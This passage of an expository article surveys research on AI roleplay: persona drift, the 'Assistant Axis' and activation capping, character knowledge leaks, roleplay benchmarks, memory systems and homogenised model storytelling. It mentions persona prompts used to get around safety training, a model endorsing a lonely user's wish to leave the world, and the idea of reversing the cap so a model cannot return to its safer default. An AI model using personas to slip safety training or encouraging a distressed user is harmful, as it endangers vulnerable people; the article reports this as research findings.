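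The simplest obstacle is the context window. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, could take in 4,096 tokens at once, or roughly 40 of those forum turns. If Ruth had been a Llama 2 program with no other memory, the sale of the lantern would have dropped out of the window before the end of session three. Since 2024, some models have accepted a million tokens, enough for about ten such campaigns. But rereading the whole history for every reply is slow and expensive, so designers often still shorten it, as CriticaLLM's did.

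A model can also make less and less use of a persona that is still in its context window. To choose each token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token persona would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token transcript and 1% in a 20,000-token one. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked this share in a small Llama 2 model. It stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply each time the other speaker's words came in. They suggest that a model's own words stay close to what is already in the transcript, while another person's words introduce new material.

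Post-training also pulls a model back towards the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B played a broker who helps people trade on inside information. Questions about the broker's past kept the model in character, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back towards the Assistant. After enough practical questions, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had gone along with every earlier request. Brannoch could slip out of character in the same way if Owen's friends keep asking him how to splice a rope.

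### Probing a persona turn by turn

Li and colleagues measured drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own instruction, such as to reply only in French. At every round, the researchers made a copy of the conversation, replaced the partner's latest message with a fixed question about what a tourist does in London, and had the chatbot answer. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1 by estimating the probability that it was in French. The researchers kept these answers out of the original conversation, so the test didn't affect later rounds.

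Researchers wrote 100 instructions covering characters, languages, answer formats and facts to remember, and averaged the scores for following them over 200 conversations. Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's lines. In a roleplay scene, a cheerful companion could gradually make a gloomy character cheerful.

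One remedy, split-softmax, increases the instruction's share of attention by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes √0.04, or 0.2, and the method shrinks all the other weights to make room. Split-softmax worked best early in a conversation, while repeating the instruction before the partner's messages worked better later but filled the context window faster. Both methods somewhat reduced the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam. The models are from 2023, and the results show only that drift and falling attention occur together, so a causal link between them remains a hypothesis.

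A persona is harder to score than a language. Suppose a model plays Brannoch and his description has four points: he is gruff, he can't read, he has never left the valley, and he charges two coppers. Here are five of his lines from different parts of an invented session:

| Brannoch's line | Fits the description? | Agrees with his earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|
| "River's high. Two coppers, and you wait." | Yes | (first line) |
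| "Never been past the weir." | Yes | Yes |
| "Notice on the mill says the bridge is shut." | No, he can't read | Yes |
| "I rowed for a merchant once, down at the port." | No, the port is outside the valley | No, the port is past the weir |
| "That must be so hard. Would it help to talk?" | No, he is gruff | Yes |

The character scores 2 out of 5, or 40%, against his description and 3 out of 4, or 75%, against his own earlier lines. If we also ask him "Can you read?" after each line, outside the conversation, and he answers "No" every time, he scores 100% on that check. A checklist that permanently fails a point after one mistake would give him 25%, because the fare is the only point he never got wrong. A report that a model keeps 75% of its persona therefore means very little until we know which check produced the number.

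The fixed questions can also come from psychology. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots discuss 36 personal themes and used standard psychological questionnaires to see whether their answers shifted. Among the nine models tested, larger ones drifted more, and giving a model a persona did not reliably help. But the themes come from an experiment in which the conversation was supposed to change how human strangers felt. Brannoch ought to be a somewhat different man after he throws the lantern into the river, and questionnaires given before and after would count that change as drift.

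### A direction that points to the Assistant

Lu and colleagues looked for drift in models' internal activity. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, answering 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions. After a model judge removed the answers that were out of character, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get a vector for each role.

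In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant sat almost at the very end, beyond nearly every consultant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

v = (average activity as the Assistant) − (average activity in fully played roles)

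They could then place any reply on this axis by projecting its activity h onto v, which gives a single number, ⟨h, v⟩. A high number means the model is close to its usual self.

To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had a stronger model play the user in 100 conversations of each of four kinds, up to 15 turns long. The three models stayed near the Assistant while they helped with code or writing, but moved away when the user was working through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply fell on the axis, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it hardly predicted how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

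This suggests that losing character is more a response to each message than a slow erosion, which would be good news for players. If a question about splicing rope can pull Brannoch out of character, a question about his brother might put him back. Li's results suggest a steadier decline, though that study measured obedience to an instruction, not distance from the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also tried holding models in place. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ on the projection:

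h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. A reply at 8 is unchanged, because min(8 − 5, 0) is 0. For a reply at 2, the cap adds 3 units of v, raising it to 5. With the floor at a typical Assistant value, harmful replies to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability did not drop. The cap also helped with vulnerable users. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a lonely user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap its reply identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

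The cap works against roleplay. With it, Qwen still accepted the role of the broker but steered every request towards something legal, and a capped model playing a villain would probably do the same. Lu and colleagues did not test how well capped models act, but they found that pushing a model in the opposite direction made it commit more fully to a role. When told to play a debugger, Qwen normally introduced itself as Qwen, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. A stronger push produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

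A game designer could therefore replace the floor with a ceiling, so that the model can't slide back into the Assistant. But that would remove a safeguard, because models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn. The role also mattered, and a model playing a demon did worse than one playing an angel at about the same distance. Users in distress fared worst. If Owen's grief for Brannoch's brother were partly his own, the ideal partner would stay in character as the gruff toll-keeper but be able to drop the role. These findings come from three mid-sized open models, none of them a leading model, talking to simulated users.

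### What two models settle into

When a model talks only to another model, its replies can drift toward a consistent end point. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a vector, subtracted the average for its topic and looked at where the debates ended up. When a model debated a copy of itself, the debates ended in a region specific to that model, whatever the topic. Removing the supporter and opponent roles made little difference.

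When two different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than if each had talked to itself. The two models rarely shifted equally. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended alone and 1 means it ends at its partner's usual position, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners picked up the habit. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a claim gradually came to support it.

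Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that, in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols.

The finding is a warning for anyone who uses models for several players, or has one model voice a whole village. Brannoch and Tace could start out as distinct characters and end up sounding the same, both talking about how meaningful their conversation has been. The finding comes from debates rather than roleplay scenes, though, and a human player might well break the pattern.

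### Characters who know too much

A character can keep the right voice and still ruin the plot by knowing something they shouldn't. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 characters from four series of novels, with each character fixed at one moment in the story. It generated 10,895 interview questions and used 600 of them for its main comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered in line with what the character should know. In the last column, the model had help, described below the table.

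| What the question tests | Example | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the future | Asking first-year Harry Potter who his wife is | 46% | 95.5% |
| Events the character missed | Asking Hermione whether she saw Harry get the Invisibility Cloak | 74% | 89% |
| Events the character saw | Asking Ron the same thing | 90% | 86% |
| General knowledge of the past, including false premises | Asking Harry how he came to be in Slytherin | 65.5% | 79.5% |

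GPT-4o failed more than half the questions about the future despite instructions not to mention later events. Giving a model relevant passages from the books lowered its score on these questions unless the researchers removed the later chapters. With unfiltered passages, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 46.5% to 33.5%.

Before the character spoke, the same model worked out when the event took place and whether the character was there, then passed on a hint. The program also supplied passages taken only from earlier in the story. This help led to large gains, but the characters became a little too cautious and sometimes denied things they had witnessed.

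GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, using a note with each question that described what the character ought to know. The notes made the judge much more accurate on 300 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand. The judge also rated personality, and the careful characters scored slightly lower. Ahn and colleagues suspect that it gave higher ratings to characters who talked freely, whether or not they should have known what they were saying.

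In *DREAM*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) built dates into the character's memory. Their system reads a novel and stores it as a graph of events, averaging 32 events and about 4,000 linked details per character. The links record cause and effect, such as an event that led to a belief and then to an action. When a scene begins, the system finds the matching moment in the graph and retrieves only what came before it.

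To test DREAM, the researchers wrote 600 scenes from 20 books, designed to tempt characters into revealing the future or acting without a reason. GPT-4o then compared pairs of dialogues. When GPT-4o also played the characters, DREAM beat CoSER's method, which uses one fixed profile per character, in 82% of comparisons on not leaking the future and 58% on acting for believable reasons. People checked GPT-4o's judgments on 60 of the scenes. A win rate shows only which of two dialogues was better, so both may have leaked the future, or neither.

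On CoSER, the gain was smaller. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.4 to 62.9, but without the dates it dropped to 58.2, below the fixed profile's score. In another test, a model had to choose what a character would do next. Switching memory systems raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than two points, from about 68% to about 70%, while telling it the character's motivation raised it to at least 94%. The motivation may have nearly revealed the answer. Even so, the result suggests that for some decisions, knowing what Tace wants helps more than a better record of where she has been.

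DREAM has a more basic limit as a game partner, because its memory comes from a finished book. It does not store events from the conversation itself, which Xiao and colleagues leave to future work. It could retrieve what Harry learned at school last year, but not that Tace sold a lantern in session three.

### Checklists for long conversations

Even a long conversation may never raise the points on which a character would fail. *TRACE Bench* (2026), from a games lab at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, therefore turns each character's description into a checklist. A second model plays an ordinary user and steers the conversation until every point has come up, without mentioning the list. It marks each point as met or failed, and a failed point stays failed. It also mentions a fact of its own and later checks whether the character remembers it.

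The lab compared this with 95 free conversations that another Chinese company, MiniMax, had published for its model M2:

| Conversation | Messages | Points that came up (of 1,112) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 102 | 820 (74%) | 24 |
| Steered by the checklist | 65 at most | 1,111 (99.9%) | 185 |

The same model failed about 3% of the points that came up in free chat and 17% of those that came up under steering. In one free chat, the earlier judge had given M2 an average of 99.5, though the conversation had drifted to old photographs and never reached the character's mafia secrets. A user trying to catch a character out will provoke mistakes that a friendly player wouldn't, and in the steered chats that user is also the judge. But players do ask about secrets, so a score of 99.5 from a chat that never reached them has little value.

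In the benchmark's overall score, character consistency counts for 45%, reply length for 15% and memory for only 5%, so a model that forgot everything its partner had told it could in principle still score 95 out of 100.

The same lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes what went wrong when the lab trained a model for long roleplay. The first version was trained on 15-turn conversations and got much worse after 10 turns. Training on a mix of lengths from 5 to 25 turns helped, but replies still grew longer as a conversation went on and sometimes copied earlier lines word for word.

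The lab then rewarded a reply only if it passed three checks: correct formatting, no more than 100 characters of speech, and no sentence too similar to an earlier one. To compare two sentences, a program listed every pair of neighbouring characters in each, then divided the number of pairs they shared by the number of different pairs across both. A score above 0.4 failed the check. A rule like this would penalise Brannoch for telling every passenger "Two coppers, and you wait", even though that is what he should say.

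On TRACE Bench's scales, this training raised the larger model's score for variety from 85 to 95 and for length from 82 to 99, while character consistency stayed at 86. Memory fell from 82.4 to 80.5, then to 79.0 after the last stage of training, slightly below the model's 79.5 before the lab trained it. Such small differences in memory mean little, since in a narrower test MiniMax's roleplay model averaged 60 for memory over five runs, with a standard deviation of 24. Still, it seems much easier to reduce rambling through training than to improve memory.

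### Keeping notes

Many roleplay systems handle memory by summarising the story as they go, but nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Tace's sale of the lantern to a stranger in session three seemed minor, and any sensible summary would have left it out.

*BOOKMARKS* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the whole story and searches it when needed. The system saves each search result with a note of how far the story had got, so the next search on the same subject only has to cover what is new. The researchers tested it on 47 characters and 9,537 cases, including questions that people had written for a mystery game.

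Searching only helps when something triggers it. Nobody at Ruth's table asked about a lantern; she thought of it because Mina was bored and she wanted something that belonged to Mina's character. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a planner does part of this job by using the current situation to identify which earlier facts the next passage might depend on before it looks anything up.

That system also stores the facts of the world separately from what each character believes. At Ruth's table, the world's record would say that Tace sold the lantern to Brannoch's brother. Tace's record would too, but Brannoch's would not until Tace confesses. The researchers report more consistent long stories and say that the same memory carries over to roleplay. *Staying In Character* (2026) likewise limits each character to facts it could have come across. *BOOKMARKS* and these two systems all date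 from the past seven months, and none has yet run a season-long game for a group of friends. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes an extra difficulty in group games, where players need one shared account of the events that affect later play, even if the program tells the story to each of them differently.

### How well people remember

None of the scores above come from human players. In *TimeChara* and *DREAM*, people only checked the judge's decisions. So we can't say whether Owen would fail more or less than 17% of the checklist under pressure.

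People forget too, which is why game masters keep notebooks and open sessions with a recap. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in the next, even though he could have checked the earlier book. But it is hard to imagine Owen forgetting after nine sessions that his own character can't read.

TRACE Bench would be a decent first way to compare people with models. Its characters have about 27 points each, so volunteers could study one for ten minutes and then type replies to the same steering user. Half could keep the description in view while they replied. A fairer comparison for long play would follow real groups, with their notes, for several months and test human and AI game masters on the same kinds of detail.

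Such a study would also have to decide what counts as a failure. If Ruth gave the lantern to the wrong character, Mina would say "no, that was mine", and the game would go on. A checklist that ignores corrections would still count this as a serious failure. But the players can only correct facts they know. If Ruth forgot who cut the rope on the boat, nobody could correct her, and the mystery might end up with no solution. Researchers should score those hidden facts separately, because a game master, human or not, has to remember them alone.

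## Stories replayed by models and compared with the author's version

A model can keep a character's voice and memories and still have the character do nothing that matters. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway, turned the characters into personas and had language models continue the stories by playing them. They then compared each replay with the canon, the author's own continuation.

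They wanted to separate the persona's effect from the model's default behaviour, which is how it acts with no character to play. If Mina's smuggler, Tace, keeps still while soldiers pass, that fits her persona. But almost anybody would keep still, so we learn little from that moment about whether the persona affected the model's behaviour.

### Freezing a story

Half of the stories are English short stories published in magazines in 2026, and half are unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. Zhang and colleagues kept only stories that none of the models could recognise or continue from memory. They cut each one off between 56% and 70% of the way through.

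GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a persona for each main character, covering values, manner of speech, relationships, secrets, a long-term motivation and a current goal. One character, Sela, is a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that has pumped its lake dry. She has learned that a woman called Yola can make a cup pour endless water by touching it, and wants that water for the poor districts.

One actor model plays all the main characters in a replay. GPT-5.6 Sol also runs the world and does much of a game master's work. It decides who acts next, rules on the consequences and plays the minor characters, but nobody steers the plot. A referee, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ends the replay when the central conflict or every character's goal is settled, or when two rounds in a row change nothing. Otherwise the replay runs to its round limit. Six actor models each played all 40 stories, for a total of 240 replays with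 a median of 18 rounds.

### Interviewing the characters

At five points in each replay, the researchers interviewed the characters in a separate copy of the story. Each character answered nine questions, each worded two ways, about their traits, relationships and knowledge. One character, Sela, should know who bought a certain mug from her father's shop, but not what happens when somebody puts wine and fruit in it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers, starting at 100 and deducting points for anything that contradicted the persona.

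All six models averaged about 87 to 96 for knowledge, relationships and traits, and the typical character's score did not fall as the story went on. These scores are less impressive given that GPT-5.5 averaged 79 on the same interviews without any personas, because it could work out much of each character from the story. Some characters, from 17% with GPT-5.5 to 34% with Qwen3.7-Plus, also failed a stricter test that required steady scores of at least 80 and no knowledge of another character's secrets. The main analysis of decisions excludes those characters.

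### Taking the persona away

The judge also listed 3,846 moments when a character faced a choice with consequences. For each one, the researchers reran the character's turn, replacing the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story." The character kept its name, its location, its memories of events and the history of the replay.

The judge then placed both actions on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes:

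- Yield: gives way or drops a plan.
- Hold: waits, watches or puts off acting.
- Press: pursues a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
- Oppose: openly refuses, accuses or makes demands.
- Cross: uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule.

Separately, the judge read the persona and the situation, but not the action, and chose the step that best fitted the persona. It could add a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supported that too.

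In one replay, Lady Isolde Varne ordered two restorers, Caspar and Nell, into separate rooms of her manor. Caspar's persona puts loyalty to companions first, so the judge chose "oppose", and Caspar did refuse to leave Nell. Without the persona, he walked towards his room as told while looking for a way out.

Adherence is the share of decisions in which the action fits the persona. Efficacy is the share in which the action fits the persona and the model would have chosen a different step without it. Here are six invented decisions for Tace:

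| Situation | Fits the persona | Tace's action | Action without the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toll-keeper names a price | Press | Press (haggles) | Press |
| Soldiers pass on the far bank | Hold | Hold (keeps still) | Hold |
| A rival tells her to leave the landing | Oppose | Oppose (refuses) | Oppose |
| Brannoch needs help with a rope | Press | Press (helps) | Press |
| A guard asks what is in her crate | Cross | Cross (lies) | Press (tells him) |
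| The guard leaves his keys on a bench | Cross | Hold (leaves them) | Hold |

Five of the six actions fit the persona, so adherence is 5/6, or 83%. Only the lie to the guard both fits the persona and differs from the default, so efficacy is 1/6, or 17%. An ordinary test of character fidelity would report the 83%, although a model given no information about Tace's character would have scored 4/6, or 67%.

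### What happened to the stories

The real figures are close to the invented ones:

| Actor model | Adherence | Default already fitted the persona | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% |

The model's default choice already fitted the persona in about three out of four decisions, and the persona changed the choice in fewer than one in five.

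Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas the author's version resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. In the author's version she accepts, and an engagement follows two years later. In all six models' replays, she neither accepts nor refuses.

Comparing the seven replays with the 39 canons slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the two counts come from different measures. The seven come from the referee's verdicts on how the replays ended. The 39 are canons that the judge scored 6 or 7 out of 7 for how settled the central tension was. By the judge's measure, 98% of the canons resolved, compared with 44 of the replays (18%), so the gap is still large. By the referee's verdicts, 118 of the 240 replays came to a standstill and 102 ran out of rounds while the story was still moving.

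The replays were also gloomier than the original stories, and their relationships were colder. Most of that difference comes from the Chinese scripts, which tend to end happily. A replay that never reaches the happy ending will naturally score lower for mood.

### Knowing a character and acting as one

Isolde is written as a character who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude Sonnet 5 played her, it expressed this view in every interview and scored 100 for traits each time. But when a decision called for force, it chose a more cautious option, as it also did without her persona.

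Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing who a character is doesn't determine how the character acts. Across 546 pairings of a character with a model, the correlation between a character's interview score for traits and its efficacy ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model.

That support is weaker than it looks, because efficacy is a poor measure of acting in character. A mild, sensible character whose persona matches the model's default would have an efficacy of zero even if the model played it perfectly. The interview scores are also bunched near the top, which makes any correlation hard to see. A better check is to compare how closely characters who failed and passed the interview test followed their personas. Those who failed scored 9 points lower on adherence with GPT-5.5 and 5 points lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but did as well or slightly better with the other four models.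 So the conclusion mostly holds. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, found the same mismatch in nine open models, whose behaviour in conversation did not follow from their own answers to short surveys.

A persona can also change what a character says or does without changing how hard they push. Tace could fool the guard with a sad story about her mother or with a forged seal, and the scale would label both "cross". Caspar turned down Isolde's arrangement by saying that no one need "perform theatre in separate corridors", and a plainer refusal would have received the same label. Much of what players enjoy about a character comes from differences like these.

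Nobody has measured efficacy in people either. If we asked Owen what he would do in Brannoch's place, and then what Brannoch would do, the two answers would often agree, because many situations have one obvious choice. People might change their choice for a character at 20% of decisions or at 60%, and until somebody measures this, we can't call the models' 16% low.

### Whether the models were too cautious

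Zhang and colleagues argue that the actor model puts a ceiling on how far a character will go. Without a persona, the models pushed less hard than the persona required at about one decision in six, and harder at about one in ten. The case is weaker for characters who had their personas. This table pools the six models, and the last column is whatever the published figures leave over:

| Step that fitted the persona | Share of decisions | Character took that step | Pushed less hard | Pushed harder |
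|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Characters who should have reached "cross" fell short a fifth of the time, and GPT-5.5's did so more than a third of the time, which fits the trouble models have with villains. But characters who should have given way pushed on a third of the time. When each row is weighted by its share of decisions, characters pushed harder than their personas at about 10% of decisions and less hard at about 7%. Labelling mistakes would explain some of these differences, since a mistake at the top of the scale can only go down and one at the bottom can only go up. Even so, the figures don't suggest that characters were timid overall.

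Stubborn characters could stall a story as easily as cautious ones, because plots often depend on somebody giving in. In the round where Isolde tries to separate the restorers, she keeps the front door shut, her servant blocks the way and Caspar refuses to move. At the end of the round, everyone is still indoors and nobody has been paid.

The instructions may also have slowed the stories down. The acting prompt permits caution, hesitation and waiting whenever they suit the character, and adds, "Never add drama for its own sake." This is reasonable in an experiment that must not push characters into things they wouldn't do. Players at a table usually get the opposite advice, and nobody reran the stories with that advice.

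### One judge and one world

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced every score. It wrote none of the characters' lines, but one of the actors came from the same company. The researchers checked its judgements against their own on several hundred items. They required it to agree with the majority of the three annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and it did. This is an easy standard, because the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance on which step fitted the persona was 0.51 out of 1, and the model's agreement with their majority was 0.54. Both figures were 0.29 for how a replay had ended. Human labels also gave a lower efficacy than the model's on the same sample, 18% against 25%.

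GPT-5.6 Sol ran the world in every replay. If it tends to give inconclusive consequences, or plays minor characters who ask for more time, stories would stall whichever model played the leads. Zhang and colleagues changed the actors and removed the personas but never changed the world model, so they can't rule this out. Six actors from six companies produced the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence of a shared habit because they all used the same world model.

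The model was also a passive game master. The referee ended the story after two rounds in which nothing changed, whereas Ruth put a warm lantern under the bench when play stalled at her table.

### An author against a cast

The canon is also a hard standard because one author controls every character. The SOTOPIA haggling scenes showed that a single writer reaches an agreement far more easily than separate players do. *ANIMASK* compares a human writing every part with a model playing each part separately, so part of the gap it finds isn't due to the difference between people and machines.

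Models that write alone resolve their stories. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories of about 5,000 words from 10,272 prompts, each taken from a story by a human author. The models favoured tidy plots with a single thread and tended to explain their themes, while the human authors moved around in time more and gave their protagonists more ambiguous choices.

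The models' endings are also easy to predict. In *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model read each story one sentence at a time and wrote 100 guesses at the ending after each sentence. Over the last fifth of the story, 61% of the guesses were wrong for *New Yorker* stories, compared with 22% for stories by ten leading models. Models therefore settle things too early when they write stories but hardly settle them at all when they play the characters, so an unwillingness to let anything be decided seems unlikely to explain both.

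Live play also often lacks the resolution that published fiction is written to reach. Ruth's ninth session ended with a lantern in the river and the brother still missing, which is a good place to stop if everyone is coming back next week, but a judge would give it a low score on whether it settles the central tension.

Having human players replay the same frozen stories would help with most of these problems. In each story, two people could play the leads from the same persona cards while a third ran the world, for the same number of rounds. At three hours a story, the 20 English stories would take 180 person-hours. If the human groups also left most stories unresolved, the gap would come from live play, but if they resolved them, it would come from a weakness in the models. Using several groups per story would show how much human versions of one scene differ, which the author's single version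 can't show. Players could also say at each decision what they would have done themselves, which would provide the missing human figure for efficacy.

### The river and the lighthouse

The replays of different stories became similar in mood, and researchers have found that models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. They then gave the models 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers using cosine similarity, the measure also used to detect the repetitive game plots. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

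Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference. But answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The models' answers were still more alike than that, but by a much smaller margin.

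They agree that models mostly compare time to a river. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models. But people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often a human group would make it. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with paid participants because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, compared models with human writing. Four small current models wrote 20,000 stories from bare requests such as "Write a story." Eleven words, including Elias, Mara, keeper and clockmaker, turned up in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half contained a lighthouse. The name Elias was 900 times more frequent in these stories than in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

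A request that vague leaves every detail to the model, but a game already has a river, a ferryman and eight sessions of history. The habit would show wherever the players had left a detail undecided. If Owen asked a model game master for the toll-keeper's name, it might well answer Elias, and it might give the group at the next table the same name.

### Restoring variety and risk

Post-training seems to cause much of the flatness. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human stories partway and had four successive versions of one model, OLMo 32B, continue them. The experiment resembles *ANIMASK* but uses a single writer. About 20% of the sentences in the *New Yorker* authors' continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the version without post-training and 7.5% for the final version. The researchers suggest rewarding models for matching the variety of human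 fiction, but haven't tested this.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for metaphors in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The wording of the answers became much more varied, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. The most common idea's share of the answers that a model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. Nobody judged whether the new metaphors were good.

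A persona works similarly, since it is also text in the prompt. In *ANIMASK*, GPT-5.5's replays with personas were about half a point closer to the canon than those without, on seven-point scales for how much was happening and how settled the conflict was. A gap of well over a point remained on each scale.

Changes to the model itself have mostly been tried on other tasks. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a method that adjusts a model's weights to make its answers less repetitive. On a test that asks for unrelated words, six models took a quarter of their output from their ten most frequent words, and the method cut that share by ten percentage points. *Fabula* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained further on particular authors' books and then wrote short passages in those authors' styles. The passages did well with expert judges who didn't know the source. MiniMax says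 the problems it works on for its roleplay model include characters who all sound alike and tension that fades over a long conversation.

None of this measures whether a character will take a risk that can't be undone. Sui and colleagues come closest, with a system that plans a story in detail before writing it, including what to hide from the reader and for how long. It closed about half of the gap in tension between models' stories and those in the *New Yorker*. A plan that fixes the ending would take away the players' freedom, as CriticaLLM's fixed plot did. But a game master could plan only the secrets, such as who cut the rope on the boat, and let the players decide what to do when they find out.
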